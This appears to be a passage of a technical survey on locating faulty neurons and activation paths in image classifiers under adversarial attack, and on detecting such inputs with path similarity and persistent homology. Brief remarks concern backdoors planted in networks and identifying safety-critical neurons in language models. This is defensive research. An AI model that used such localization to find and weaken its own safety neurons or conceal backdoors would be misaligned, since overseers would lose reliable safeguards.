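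Li and colleagues applied this to the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18, using the 8,200 CIFAR-10 test images it classified correctly and an adversarial copy of each. They also compared classes of images rather than a single pair. For each neuron, they computed a confidence interval for the weighted activation over images of the original class, and another for the class the network wrongly predicted. The score is the gap between the intervals, or zero if they overlap. For example, intervals of 2.0 to 2.4 and 0.9 to 1.3 give a score of 0.7. They found this ranking more stable than one based on a single pair, as one would expect from averaging over many images. The weighting is straightforward only because this layer feeds the logits almost directly. An earlier neuron affects the logits through many paths, so no single weight describes its effect.

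*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* measures how an attack changes the activations of the neurons most important to each class. To find out how important a neuron is for cats, one of its methods switches the neuron off and measures how far the "cat" logit falls on pictures of cats. The averages below are for five adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10.

| Neurons important to | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
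|---|---|---|
| The true class | −33% | −48% |
| The wrongly predicted class | +33% | none predicted |
| Other classes | +0.2% | −4% |

The true class's neurons lost more activity, on average, when the attack failed than when it succeeded. As in the cat, dog and bird example, only the rise in the activity of the predicted class's neurons accompanied the errors. This rise appeared in all five networks and ranged from 16% to 57%. When attacks failed, the change in activity for other classes was less consistent, with a fall in three networks and a rise in two.

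The paper then uses the ranking as a defence. The network first classifies a slightly noisy copy of the image. It then keeps the 50 neurons in its second-to-last layer that are most important to the predicted class, switches off the rest of that layer, and classifies the image again. On one large network, this raised accuracy under the strongest of nine attacks from 56.12% to 57.88%. Keeping 50 random neurons for each class gave 56.15%, so the small gain depended on the ranking.

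The control left on only 50 random neurons out of the layer's 640, yet accuracy on normal images was still 85.33%, compared with 85.36% for the whole network. With information spread so widely, a single neuron in the layer is unlikely to account for a failure.

### Counting and measuring compared

Counting needs no matched pairs, so it works on naturally misread digits as well as on adversarial examples, and an extreme activation has no more weight than any other. However, it needs a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a neuron that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 goes from active to inactive, while one that falls from 5 to 0.6 stays active. In the network with two pixels and three neurons, the two middle neurons never exceed 0.40, so DeepFault would record both as inactive on every run and miss the error.

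Measuring the shift avoids the threshold but makes scores depend on scale. If activations are typically around 100 in one layer and around 1 in another, a modest change in the first will outrank a complete reversal in the second. A network with smaller activations throughout would also look less sensitive, even if it were no more robust. Cohen's d deals with this by dividing each difference by the spread of that neuron's activations.

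*SEAL* (2026) standardizes within a part of the network instead. It looks for neurons involved in safety in language models, and starts from the difference Δ between a neuron's average activation on harmful and on harmless prompts. It then compares the size of that difference with the sizes for all neurons in the same module:

z = (|Δ| − mean of |Δ|) / standard deviation of |Δ|

A neuron counts as safety-critical if its z-score exceeds 2. The z-score makes modules with different scales comparable, but the cut-off is relative. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 2.3% of neurons will pass it, whether or not any of them has much to do with safety. Unlike Cohen's d, the formula also doesn't account for each neuron's own spread, so it favors noisy neurons.

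Neither approach works well for a neuron that responds to several things. Suppose a neuron responds to both cat ears and car wheels, and the network fails because it mistakes a shadow for a wheel. The count for this neuron will include every cat picture the network classifies correctly, which lowers its suspiciousness. The average shift also mixes the two roles. Scoring each class separately, as DeepFault does, helps when the roles belong to different classes. This becomes difficult with many classes, because more neurons matter to several of them. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* had to keep 750 of 2,048 neurons for each class instead of 50.

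*DeepProv* (2025) records how often neurons are active in each layer and how strongly. Both scores differed between normal and adversarial inputs.

### SUNTest and a threshold for each neuron

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models*, kept DeepFault's counts and formulas but replaced the fixed threshold with one for each neuron. To set a neuron's threshold, their method, SUNTest, runs the network on its training images, divides the range of the neuron's outputs into 1,000 equal intervals, and takes the average of the 100 intervals that contain the most images. A neuron therefore counts as active when its output is above its usual level. SUNTest scores a single layer near the output, which had 120 to 512 neurons in the eight image classifiers they tested.

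They also tested the most suspicious neurons by reversing the sign of their weights instead of altering images. If those neurons had been pushing the network towards wrong answers, its error rate should fall. They tested eight networks on five mixtures of normal and adversarial images, ranging from 20% to 100% adversarial, for a total of 40 comparisons.

SUNTest had a lower error rate than both DeepFault and a third method, NNSlicer, in 36 of the 40 cases when the top 10% of neurons were reversed, and in 39 when the top 20% were. Averaged over the eight networks, SUNTest's error rate was 3.3 percentage points below the unmodified network's for the top 10% and 2.3 points below for the top 20%. (The paper prints 2.90 and 2.01, apparently because the total for eight networks was divided by nine.) The advantage over DeepFault was about 1.0 and 1.8 points, respectively, so choosing a threshold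 for each neuron seems to help a little.

It is less clear that the reversed neurons were the faulty ones. The largest improvements came from mixtures with many adversarial images, which the networks nearly always got wrong, and damage alone can lower the error rate on such images. A VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 was wrong on 97.66% of adversarial images, while random guessing among the ten classes would be wrong on 90%. Reversing 10% of the neurons reduced the network's error rate to 94.67%, and reversing 60% reduced it to 85.11%. But on the mixture with only 20% adversarial images, reversing 60% raised the error rate from 32% to 95%, which means the network had practically stopped working.

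CIFAR-100 gives better evidence. Reversing 10% of the neurons in a VGG-19 lowered its error rate on adversarial images from 97.06% to 91.67%, though most of the failures remained. Damage to the network does not explain the improvement, because random answers would be wrong 99% of the time.

The effect on normal images can be estimated from the published figures by assuming that adversarial images had the same error rate in the 20% mixture as in the wholly adversarial set. By this estimate, reversing 10% of the neurons increased errors on normal images in six of the eight networks, by about 0.5 to 3.6 points. Errors stayed the same in one network and fell by about 0.6 points in the other. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the suspicious neurons may also help to classify other inputs. This part of their evaluation did not compare the suspicious neurons with randomly chosen ones, so it does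 not show how much of the improvement came from the ranking.

The best formula depended on how many neurons SUNTest reversed. At 10%, Ochiai did best in 21 of the 40 comparisons, Tarantula in 15 and DStar in 4. At 20%, DStar did best in 18, Ochiai in 14 and Tarantula in 8. DStar's 18 included 7 of the 10 CIFAR-10 comparisons, although it had failed on CIFAR-10 in DeepFault's test. Both suggested reasons for that failure fit this result. SUNTest scores only one late layer, so no early neurons can be selected, and if each neuron's threshold is set at its usual level, few neurons can be active all the time.

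### Scores that use more than activity

Later methods also measure how a neuron or weight affects the error. *FairFLRep* (2025) describes one that examines only the weights leading into the last layer. For each weight, it computes how much the weight influences the output and how much a small change in it would change the error. It keeps a weight only if no other weight is higher on both measures. These measures bear more directly on whether a weight is defective than a neuron's activity does, because a neuron can be active in every failure even though adjusting its weights would correct none of them.

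*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) compares a faulty network with a clean one, using an input that the faulty network gets wrong and a set of normal inputs. It divides responsibility for the error among the network's parts using Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. A part's Shapley value is the average difference that adding it makes, over every possible order of adding the parts. The method scores the layers first, then the activations within the suspicious layers, and finally traces each suspicious activation to the weights that produced it.

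A clean network shows what a neuron should have done on the failing input, which DeepFault and SUNTest cannot determine. Developers may have a clean network if somebody planted a backdoor in a later copy, but they won't have one if the network has misread the same untidy 4s since the end of its training.

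## Tracing the connections that produced a prediction

A neuron affects a prediction only through its outgoing connections. A very active neuron can make no difference if those connections have weights close to zero or lead to neurons that the prediction does not depend on. For a neuron in the last layer before the logits, multiplying its activation by the outgoing weight to a logit gives its contribution to that logit. A neuron further back reaches the output through many connections, so researchers have to work out which ones mattered. They look for the group of neurons and connections that produced a prediction, which they call a path, and compare the paths of normal and abnormal inputs. The path methods described here date from 2018 to 2023 and apply to image classifiers, though researchers now trace the outputs of language models in a similar way.

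### The smallest set of neurons that preserves a prediction

Liu and colleagues use a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog with a ball to illustrate the problem. The most active feature map in ResNet101 responded to balls, and the next most active responded to dogs' heads. Activity alone would suggest that the ball mattered most, although a ball is little evidence that a dog is a sheepdog.

Their tool, AEVis, looks instead for the smallest set of neurons that could produce the same prediction without the others. For an input *x*, it tries to find the set S that minimizes

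(p(*x*) − p(*x*; S))² + λ|S|²

Here p(*x*) is the prediction of the whole network, p(*x*; S) is the prediction using only the neurons in S, and |S| is the number of neurons in S. The constant λ sets the penalty for a larger set. Suppose the whole network gives "sheepdog" a probability of 0.90, and λ is 0.001:

| Neurons in S | Prediction | Squared error | Size penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
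| 2 | 0.60 | 0.0900 | 0.004 | 0.0940 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.0004 | 0.009 | 0.0094 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.0160 |

The set of three has the lowest total, because a fourth neuron would improve the prediction too little to justify its cost.

Nobody can check every possible set in a real network. Even thirty neurons have more than a billion subsets. Liu and colleagues therefore select whole feature maps, and they do so one layer at a time. They also let each feature map be partly included, with a value between 0 and 1, and estimate the effect of removing it as

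effect of removal ≈ activation × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes when the activation changes slightly. If the ball map has an activation of 8 and a gradient of 0.002, removing it would lower the prediction by about 0.016. Removing a head map with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.06 would lower the prediction by about 0.30.

When the team applied this to the sheepdog, the ball map was no longer among the top five. Four of the five responded to recognizable features such as a dog's ears or head. The fifth responded to white stripes with black edges, and at first nobody understood why a sheepdog's label should depend on it. After loading more photographs, they noticed that sheepdogs have a white strip between their dark eyes.

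The estimate can be inaccurate because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and removing a feature map is a large change. If two feature maps detect the same ear and either is sufficient for the prediction, both gradients may be close to zero, even though the prediction would fail if both maps were removed. AEVis also selects each layer's feature maps with all the other layers intact, so the combined selection may not preserve the prediction. In 2018, Liu and colleagues judged the selections by looking at what the feature maps responded to.

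Another example shows that a failure can have more than one location. ResNet101 labelled an altered photograph of a cannon as a racket, with a probability of 0.997. A feature map that responded to the cannon's large wheel in the original photograph did not respond in the altered copy. Other feature maps responded to the copy as if it showed the head and throat of a racket. Restoring the response to the wheel might not correct the label while those other responses remained, but the team did not test this.

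In a 2020 extension, Liu and colleagues reported that the selected paths are not unique. Some neurons have similar roles, so the search may pick one ear detector for the normal panda and a different one for the altered panda, even if both were active in both runs. The paths would then differ at a point where the network processed the two images in the same way. The revised method removes some of these accidental differences by favouring feature maps shared by the normal and adversarial paths. As a result, the overlap between the paths is partly produced by the method.

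With the new version, an expert from the first study re-examined the panda that the network had labelled a monkey. The network's response to the panda's ear was missing, and he traced this back to a feature map that had failed to respond to the ear's outline. The apparent source of the failure therefore depended on how far back he could look with the tool. The altered panda's path also began to merge with that of real monkeys at a later layer, a pattern the 2018 version had not detected.

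### Following contributions backward

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, developed a procedure that needs no search over sets. They borrowed the idea from path profiling, in which software engineers record the sequences of code blocks that a program runs through. Their effective path starts at the predicted class and runs backward. For each neuron on the path, the algorithm keeps the smallest set K of incoming connections that satisfies

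Σ (a × w) ≥ θ × v

The sum covers the connections in K. For each one, a is the activation that enters the connection and w is its weight, so a × w is its contribution. The value v is what the receiving neuron computes before its activation function, and θ is the share of that value that the kept connections must supply. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Put the logit of the predicted class on the path, and no other neuron from the last layer.
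2. Calculate the contribution of every connection that leads into that neuron.
3. Keep the connections in order of contribution, largest first, until their total reaches θ × v.
4. Add the neurons from which the kept connections come, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of them.
5. Continue in this way to the first layer.

The table below shows one step for a neuron with a value of 2.0. With θ = 0.5, the kept connections must together contribute at least 1.0.

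| Activation | Weight | Contribution | Running total | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | yes |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.7 | no |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 | no |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.0 | no |

The first two connections are enough. The method leaves out the most active neuron, which has an activation of 8, because its connection is weak, and includes the least active one because its connection is strong. Raising θ to 0.8 would raise the requirement to 1.6, which would add the third connection, and a θ of 1 would keep all five.

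The algorithm handles some layers differently. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input only from a small region of the previous layer, so the algorithm ranks only the connections from that region. A max-pooling layer passes on the largest of several inputs, and the algorithm follows only that input. ResNet-50 also has skip connections, which carry activations past several layers, so the algorithm collects neurons from both the ordinary route and the skip.

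Negative contributions never enter an effective path. If the neuron in the example had a sixth input that contributed −0.6, its value would be 1.4 and the threshold 0.7. The connection that contributes 0.8 would then be enough to reach the threshold by itself, and adding the negative one would only lower the total. An effective path therefore shows which connections supported the predicted label but not which ones suppressed the correct label. If an alteration makes a network stop predicting "panda" by strengthening connections that lower the panda logit, those connections will not appear in the path for "monkey".

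### Class paths and image-class similarity

Because an effective path either includes a connection or leaves it out, the paths of several images can be merged into one. Qiu and colleagues define a class path as every connection that appears in the path of at least one correctly classified training image of that class. When they merged the paths of all the training images, with θ at 0.5, the result still contained only a minority of each network's connections:

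| Network | Share of connections on the merged path |
|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 13.8% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| AlexNet | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% |
| Inception-v4 | 41.7% |

The connections that the algorithm leaves out may still matter, since they can supply up to half of each neuron's value. Qiu and colleagues say that accuracy dropped immediately when they switched off parts of the path, but they do not report switching off the same number of other connections, which might also have lowered accuracy.

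The similarity of two class paths is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two paths of 300 connections each that share 200 contain 400 different connections in total, so their similarity is 0.5. This measure depends only on which connections the paths contain, whereas topological comparisons describe the shape of the whole activated network.

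In LeNet-5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the paths for two different digits had an average similarity of about 0.5. The digit 1 had the most distinctive path, with an average similarity to the others of about 0.35, and the paths for 5 and 8 were the most alike, at 0.60. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, two kinds of flower likewise had more similar paths than a flower and a vehicle, although the method used no information about these broader groups. Path similarity thus seems to reflect something about how alike the classes look.

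A single image uses far fewer connections than a whole class, so for image-class similarity they divide by the size of the image's path only:

similarity = connections shared with the class path / connections in the image's path

An image's path is compared with the path for the class the network predicts, so an altered panda image that the network labels "monkey" is compared with the monkey path. If the image's path has 200 connections and 190 of them are also on the class path, the similarity is 0.95.

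In LeNet-5, nearly all normal test images had a similarity close to 1, even though none of them had been used to build the class paths. Most adversarial images scored lower. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that altered images were farther from real members of the predicted class than the originals were.

### Where adversarial paths depart from the class path

Qiu and colleagues calculated the similarity separately for each layer of AlexNet and ResNet-50. The adversarial images departed most from the class path around the boundary between the convolutional layers and the fully connected layers near the output in AlexNet, and in the last several layers in ResNet-50. All five attacks they tested at this stage produced almost the same pattern.

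The measure does not establish that the failure arises in those layers. Class paths tend to be denser in early layers, where many classes use the same connections. If a class path contained 80% of a layer's connections, even a random selection from that layer would have an average similarity of 0.8. The measure is therefore less sensitive to departures in early layers.

Tracing backward can also make an early layer appear to process two images differently when it did not. Suppose the layer has exactly the same activations for the original and the altered image, and the two runs begin to differ later. The traces may then reach the early layer through different neurons and select different connections there. Comparing activations, as in the panda case, avoids this problem because a layer with identical activations always has a similarity of 1.

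Qiu and colleagues also traced paths from the class with the second-highest logit and compared them with that class's path. This reversed the pattern, and adversarial images' paths matched the class path more closely than normal images' paths did, because the second-ranked class for an adversarial image is often the correct one. If the network labels an altered image of a panda "monkey" and ranks "panda" second, much of the support for "panda" may still be present. For a normal image of a panda, the second-ranked class is a wrong answer, so the image follows that class's path less closely.

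### Using paths to detect adversarial images

Qiu and colleagues combined the two patterns into a detector. It adds up the similarities to the predicted class over all layers, with a learned weight for each layer, and subtracts a similar weighted sum for the second-ranked class. If the result is below a threshold, the detector flags the image. They learned the weights from 10% of their adversarial images and tested the detector on the rest.

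They report the detector's performance as an AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen adversarial image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Network | Images | AUC across five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Handwritten digits | 0.91–0.95 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet photographs | 0.82–0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs | 0.82–0.89 |

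An AUC of 0.82 means that, given a normal image and an adversarial image, the detector ranks them in the wrong order 18% of the time. It generalized fairly well to attacks missing from its training data, which suggests that the attacks disturb paths in a similar way. But detecting known attacks does not show that it can detect attacks designed with the detector in mind.

The detector also recognized 93.85% of randomly generated images given to LeNet-5, and separated such images from photographs in AlexNet with an AUC of 0.91. An unusual path may therefore only mean that the input is unlike the training images. Results for naturally misclassified images, and for photographs with random noise as large as the adversarial change, would help to narrow this down, but Qiu and colleagues do not report them.

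Detection did not require tracing the path all the way back. In AlexNet, the last three layers were enough for every type of abnormal image except random ones, which needed a fourth. In ResNet-50, performance levelled off within ten layers. The choice of θ also mattered little above a certain point. For one attack on AlexNet, the AUC was 0.77 with θ at 0.1 and 0.86 at both 0.5 and 1. Leaving out weaker connections saved storage and time but did not make the detector more accurate.

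Qiu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, critical data routing paths. As they describe it, that method adds an adjustable gate to each feature map and retrains the gates for every image. The result is a list of gate values between 0 and 10, with 1,152 numbers for AlexNet and 15,104 for ResNet-50. These lists cannot be merged into class paths as effective paths can, because the same feature map may have a different value for each image. The retraining also takes time:

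| Seconds per image | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical data routing path | 106.4 | 406.3 |
| Effective path, all layers | 1.43 | 68.32 |
| Effective path, last layers only | 0.43 | 0.83 |

Extracting a full effective path was about 74 times faster for AlexNet and 6 times faster for ResNet-50. In tests on AlexNet, detectors based on effective paths were also more accurate in most cases, although the simplest version did slightly worse on random images and on photographs with an adversarial patch. The largest speedups apply only to detection, because finding an early source of a failure requires the full path, which took over a minute per image on ResNet-50.

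### Adding suspiciousness scores to paths

Low similarity to a class path shows that an image is unusual, but not which neurons on the path are associated with errors. To find those neurons, NP-SBFL, the method in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, selects the neurons that matter to each prediction and then applies the same kind of suspiciousness score as DeepFault.

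It selects the neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the predicted class's logit and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. The amount that neuron j receives is called its relevance:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) × Rₖ

For each neuron k in the next layer, the fraction is j's share of the total input to k, so j receives that share of k's relevance. If the logit of 2.0 is the sum of the five contributions in the earlier table, the five neurons receive 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If the neuron with a relevance of 0.8 has two inputs that contribute 3 and 1 to its value, they receive three quarters and one quarter of 0.8, or 0.6 and 0.2. A neuron that feeds several others receives a share from each, and the relevance in every layer adds up to the original 2.0.

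In each layer, NP-SBFL then keeps the fewest neurons whose combined relevance exceeds 70% of the logit. In the example, the threshold is 1.4, so it keeps the first three neurons, whose relevance totals 1.7. It repeats this for many inputs and computes a suspiciousness score for each of these neurons with Tarantula, Ochiai or Barinel. Barinel is the share of a neuron's active runs that failed. The *k* highest-scoring neurons in each layer form the suspicious path.

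NP-SBFL defines a path more loosely than Qiu and colleagues define their effective path. It ranks the neurons of each layer separately, so the top neuron in one layer may have only a weak connection to the top neuron in the next.

To test the selected neurons, the method alters correctly classified images to raise the neurons' activations, much as Eniser and colleagues did for DeepFault. It does this in one of two ways. Plain gradient ascent raises all the activations together, while multi-stage gradient ascent raises them layer by layer, trying to keep the neurons in earlier layers active. The experiments used six networks with the same layouts as those in DeepFault's test.

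### How much of the gain comes from localization

The paper reports a "fault detection rate" of 96.75% for NP-SBFL with multi-stage ascent, 60.61% for NP-SBFL with plain ascent, and 89.90% for DeepFault. The first figure comes from the Tarantula formula and the other two from Ochiai. The table compares all three methods using the same formula. Each number is an average of 18 published results, from six networks with three values of *k* each.

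| Formula | DeepFault | NP-SBFL, plain ascent | NP-SBFL, multi-stage ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 34.4% | 66.9% | 96.8% |
| Ochiai | 89.9% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| Barinel | 34.4% | 46.2% | 50.8% |

With Ochiai, DeepFault beats both versions of NP-SBFL by about 29 points. With Tarantula, the multi-stage version is 30 points ahead of the plain version. Both target the same neurons, so that part of the gain must come from how the method generates images.

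The rate is also hard to interpret. One passage defines it as failed tests divided by all tests, but this cannot be right, because DeepFault with Ochiai has a rate of 100% on the largest CIFAR-10 network, which classified over 99% of the altered images correctly. The numbers make more sense as the share of misclassified images on which the suspicious path was active.

A high rate on that definition can be almost automatic. A neuron is active if its output is above zero, and the path apparently counts as active if at least one of its *k* neurons in every layer is active. In one digit network, each layer had 20 neurons and *k* was as high as 10, so the path could include half of each layer. With *k* at 10, every method scored at least 99.9% on every digit network.

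A second published figure appears to show how often the path was active across all altered images, including those the network still classified correctly. For multi-stage ascent with Tarantula, the average is 96.9%, compared with 96.8% for the misclassified images. If that reading is correct, activity on the suspicious path did not distinguish errors from correct answers.

The share of altered images that the networks misclassified is a more useful measure. On CIFAR-10, DeepFault and plain ascent used the same step size and the same limit on the change to the image, so the comparison between them mainly reflects the choice of neurons. Averages over the three CIFAR-10 networks are as follows:

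| Formula | DeepFault | NP-SBFL, plain ascent | NP-SBFL, multi-stage ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 34% | 39% | 68% |
| Ochiai | 21% | 39% | 79% |
| Barinel | 34% | 39% | 79% |

Choosing neurons by path raised the error rate by 5 to 18 points. Switching to multi-stage ascent raised it by a further 29 to 40 points, so most of the improvement over DeepFault comes from image generation.

With Tarantula, neither DeepFault nor NP-SBFL consistently chose neurons that caused more errors. DeepFault's neurons caused more than NP-SBFL's on the smallest CIFAR-10 network (54% against 30%), but far fewer on the largest (8% against 38%). The two methods tended to choose the same neurons in the fully connected digit networks and mostly different ones in the convolutional networks. Path information may matter more in convolutional networks, but three networks are too few to tell.

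Some of multi-stage ascent's success may come from changing the images more. On the digits, its total change to the pixels was 1.4 to 2.2 times DeepFault's. Its altered CIFAR-10 images also looked less natural by a standard measure.

Eniser and colleagues had targeted randomly chosen neurons for comparison. The evaluation of NP-SBFL included no such comparison, and it did not test whether the method could find a known fault planted in a network. The results therefore show that the selected neurons can be used to cause errors, but not that those neurons caused the networks' original errors.

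### Displaying normal and adversarial paths side by side

Bluff, a tool by Das and colleagues, leaves the judgement to a person. It draws the feature maps of InceptionV1 as points, with one row per group of layers and the output at the top. It groups the points by the class they matter for, and separates those that matter only on attacked images. Lines between the points show the connections, and thicker lines carry more activation.

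Das and colleagues calculate the thickness by multiplying the activation of the earlier feature map by the weights that lead to the later one. They take the largest result for each image, then the median over a set of images. A user can also highlight the feature maps whose activity rose or fell most under an attack, along with their connections.

In one example, the network labelled altered images of pandas as armadillos. The alterations had activated a feature map that responds to brown birds, whose roundish brown bodies look somewhat like an armadillo's. That feature map fed others that respond to scales, bumps and mesh patterns, which supported the wrong label. A ranking of single neurons would have listed these feature maps separately, without showing that the first fed the others.

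Bluff still chooses which feature maps to display by their activity, and uses weights only for the lines between them. A very active but irrelevant feature map, like the ball detector in the sheepdog photograph, could therefore appear prominently. The lines also mainly show connections that raise activity, so, like effective paths, they largely miss connections that suppress it.

Das and colleagues used the display to compare weak and strong attacks. They counted feature maps that were highly active on attacked images but not important to either class:

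| Original and predicted class | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback snake labelled vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance labelled street sign | 42 | 16 |
| Panda labelled armadillo | 29 | 8 |

For the snakes, the feature maps under the weak attack included some that respond to spider legs, blue birds and car hoods. Das and colleagues conclude that weak attacks work by combining many unrelated features. If so, the weakest attacks are the hardest to localize, because no single feature map on the path accounts for much of the error. The evidence is limited to a few pairs of classes in one network, and they had not yet added a way to switch off a feature map and see whether the label changed.

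## Comparing the structure of the whole activated network

An effective path keeps only the connections that contribute most to a prediction. If an adversarial change works by adding up many small effects, as Das and colleagues concluded about weak attacks, some of those effects may pass through connections that the path leaves out. Other methods therefore start with every connection and compare the overall structure of the network's activity on different inputs.

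They do this with an induced graph, a map of the network in which every connection has a strength for one particular input. The strength is the connection's contribution, the activation a that enters it times its weight w, without the sign:

strength = |a × w|

The activations change with the input, so each input has its own graph. Effective paths leave out connections that suppress a neuron, but in this graph they count as much as connections that excite it.

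### Persistent homology on five neurons

Persistent homology describes the structure of a graph without requiring a cut-off between strong and weak connections. It starts with no connections and adds them one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Each connection forms a new piece from two neurons, attaches a neuron to an existing piece, joins two pieces or closes a loop within one. When two pieces join, the older one continues and the newer one ends. For each piece, researchers plot the connection strengths at which it started and ended as one point on a persistence diagram.

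An example network has two input pixels, P and Q, two middle neurons, A and B, and an output neuron, C. A computes 2P and B computes P + 3Q. C computes the logit 1.5A − 0.1B − 2.6, and a positive logit again means "panda". The change to Q is far larger than in a real adversarial example so that the numbers are easy to read.

| | Normal input | Abnormal input |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels P and Q | 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.5 |
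| Strength of A to C | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Strength of P to A | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Strength of P to B | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Strength of Q to B | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Strength of B to C | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Logit | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Answer | panda | monkey |

For the normal input, A and C form the first piece at 3.0. P, B and Q then attach to it in turn, and the last connection closes a loop. No other piece forms, so the diagram has one point, which represents a piece that starts at 3.0 and never ends.

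For the abnormal input, the first piece starts at 2.7 and P attaches at 1.8. The next connection, at 1.5, links Q to B. Neither Q nor B belongs to the first piece, so they start a second one, which ends at 0.9 when the connection from P to B joins the two pieces. The diagram therefore has an extra point, with a start of 1.5 and an end of 0.9.

The extra point distinguishes the two inputs but is a poor guide to the source of the error. It comes from Q and B, whereas 0.30 of the logit's 0.41 fall came through A. Restoring A's normal activation in the abnormal run raises the logit to 0.16 and changes the answer back to "panda", while restoring B's raises it only to −0.03.

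Researchers compare the much larger diagrams of real networks using a Wasserstein distance, which is calculated by matching the points of two diagrams as closely as possible and adding up the remaining gaps. In *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, Gebhart and Schrater (2017) warn that completely different parts of a network can produce similar diagrams, because a diagram does not record which neurons formed each piece. They therefore traced the longest-lasting pieces back to their neurons.

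### The strongest connections

Gebhart and Schrater tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One layer had about 25.7 million connections, so they kept only the strongest 1% in each layer. They recorded which neurons appeared in the long-lasting pieces for each digit. One of their detectors flagged an image if its neurons matched a different digit better than the one the network predicted. They report 98% accuracy in detecting adversarial images.

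This kind of detector works only if an adversarial image still activates much of the structure of its true class. In *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) found that it often does. They trained a simple classifier on the graphs of normal images, then applied it to adversarial images, all of which the network had misclassified. The classifier identified the true class of 70% to 83% of them, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

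The adversarial image's structure contained more connections than the original's in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the network. The added connections did not match those typical of the wrongly predicted class. Gebhart and colleagues conclude that adversarial changes alter the activity produced by the original image instead of producing activity typical of that class.

### Under-optimized connections

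Networks usually have more weights than they need, and developers can often remove most of them after training without losing accuracy. In *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022) hypothesized that normal inputs rely mostly on a few well-trained "highway" connections, while the extra activity from adversarial inputs spreads through under-optimized connections, which training changed little.

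To find such connections, they compared the size of each weight before and after training:

magnitude increase = |weight after training| − |weight before training|

In each layer they analysed, they kept a fraction q of the connections, those with the smallest increases. A weight that grows from 0.02 to 0.50 has an increase of 0.48 and is well optimized by this measure, while one that goes from 0.30 to 0.31 has an increase of only 0.01. The measure does not fully match the hypothesis. A weight that goes from −0.30 to 0.31 also scores 0.01, although training reversed its effect. A weight that shrinks from 0.40 to 0.10 scores −0.30, so the method would select it early even though training changed it a lot.

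The selection depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. Goibert and colleagues then computed a persistence diagram from these connections alone, for four networks:

| Network | Images | Connections kept | Layers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 2.5% | All |
| LeNet | Clothing | 5% | All |
| ResNet | House numbers | 27.5% | Last convolutional and linear layers |
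| ResNet | CIFAR-10 photographs | 30% | Last convolutional and linear layers |

Normal and adversarial digit images differed visibly in the number of points in their diagrams. For the harder cases, the researchers built a detector, trained only on normal images, that flags any input with an unusual diagram. They tested it against three attacks, one of which uses only the network's outputs.

They compared it with two established detectors. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's activations lie from those typical of each class, and the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector examines how they are spaced relative to their neighbours. The persistence diagrams gave better results on the first three networks and similar results on CIFAR-10. These are the AUCs for one attack on the house-number network:

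| Detector | Trained on normal images only | Trained on adversarial images too |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence diagrams | 0.873 | 0.884 |
| LID | 0.776 | 0.835 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.712 | 0.772 |

A plain list of the selected connections' strengths, with no topology, was competitive with the two established detectors on the LeNets, so the strengths themselves carry some of the information.

The method did less well on CIFAR-100. The researchers did not have the initial weights of the network they downloaded, so they selected the connections with the smallest final weights instead. The diagrams outperformed LID against one attack, but both methods could hardly distinguish normal from adversarial images for the other two.

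Successful detection shows that adversarial activity reaches the under-optimized connections, but it might reach all the others too. Goibert and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the CIFAR-10 network using the well-optimized connections instead, and the AUC was lower. This suggests that the under-optimized connections in that network carried more information about the attack, though they may still have had little effect on the label.

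### Removing under-optimized connections

If these connections make a network vulnerable, removing them should make it more robust. Goibert and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. In a network with ReLU activations, the rate at which a logit changes with a pixel is

∂logit / ∂pixel = Σ (product of the weights along each active path)

The sum covers every route from the pixel to the logit on which all the connections have a strength above zero. Removing connections leaves fewer routes, which may make the logit less sensitive to the pixel. It may also make it more sensitive, because the products can have different signs. If two routes contribute 3 and −2.9, the total is 0.1, and removing the second raises it to 3.

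The evidence comes from one LeNet trained on handwritten digits. Goibert and colleagues removed different shares of its under-optimized connections and attacked each version. Some removal appeared to help, and a level of 67% looked best, but they say only that it "might be helpful". They also retrained the remaining connections, so each version is a new network rather than the original with some connections removed. They report no comparison with removing the same number of other connections.

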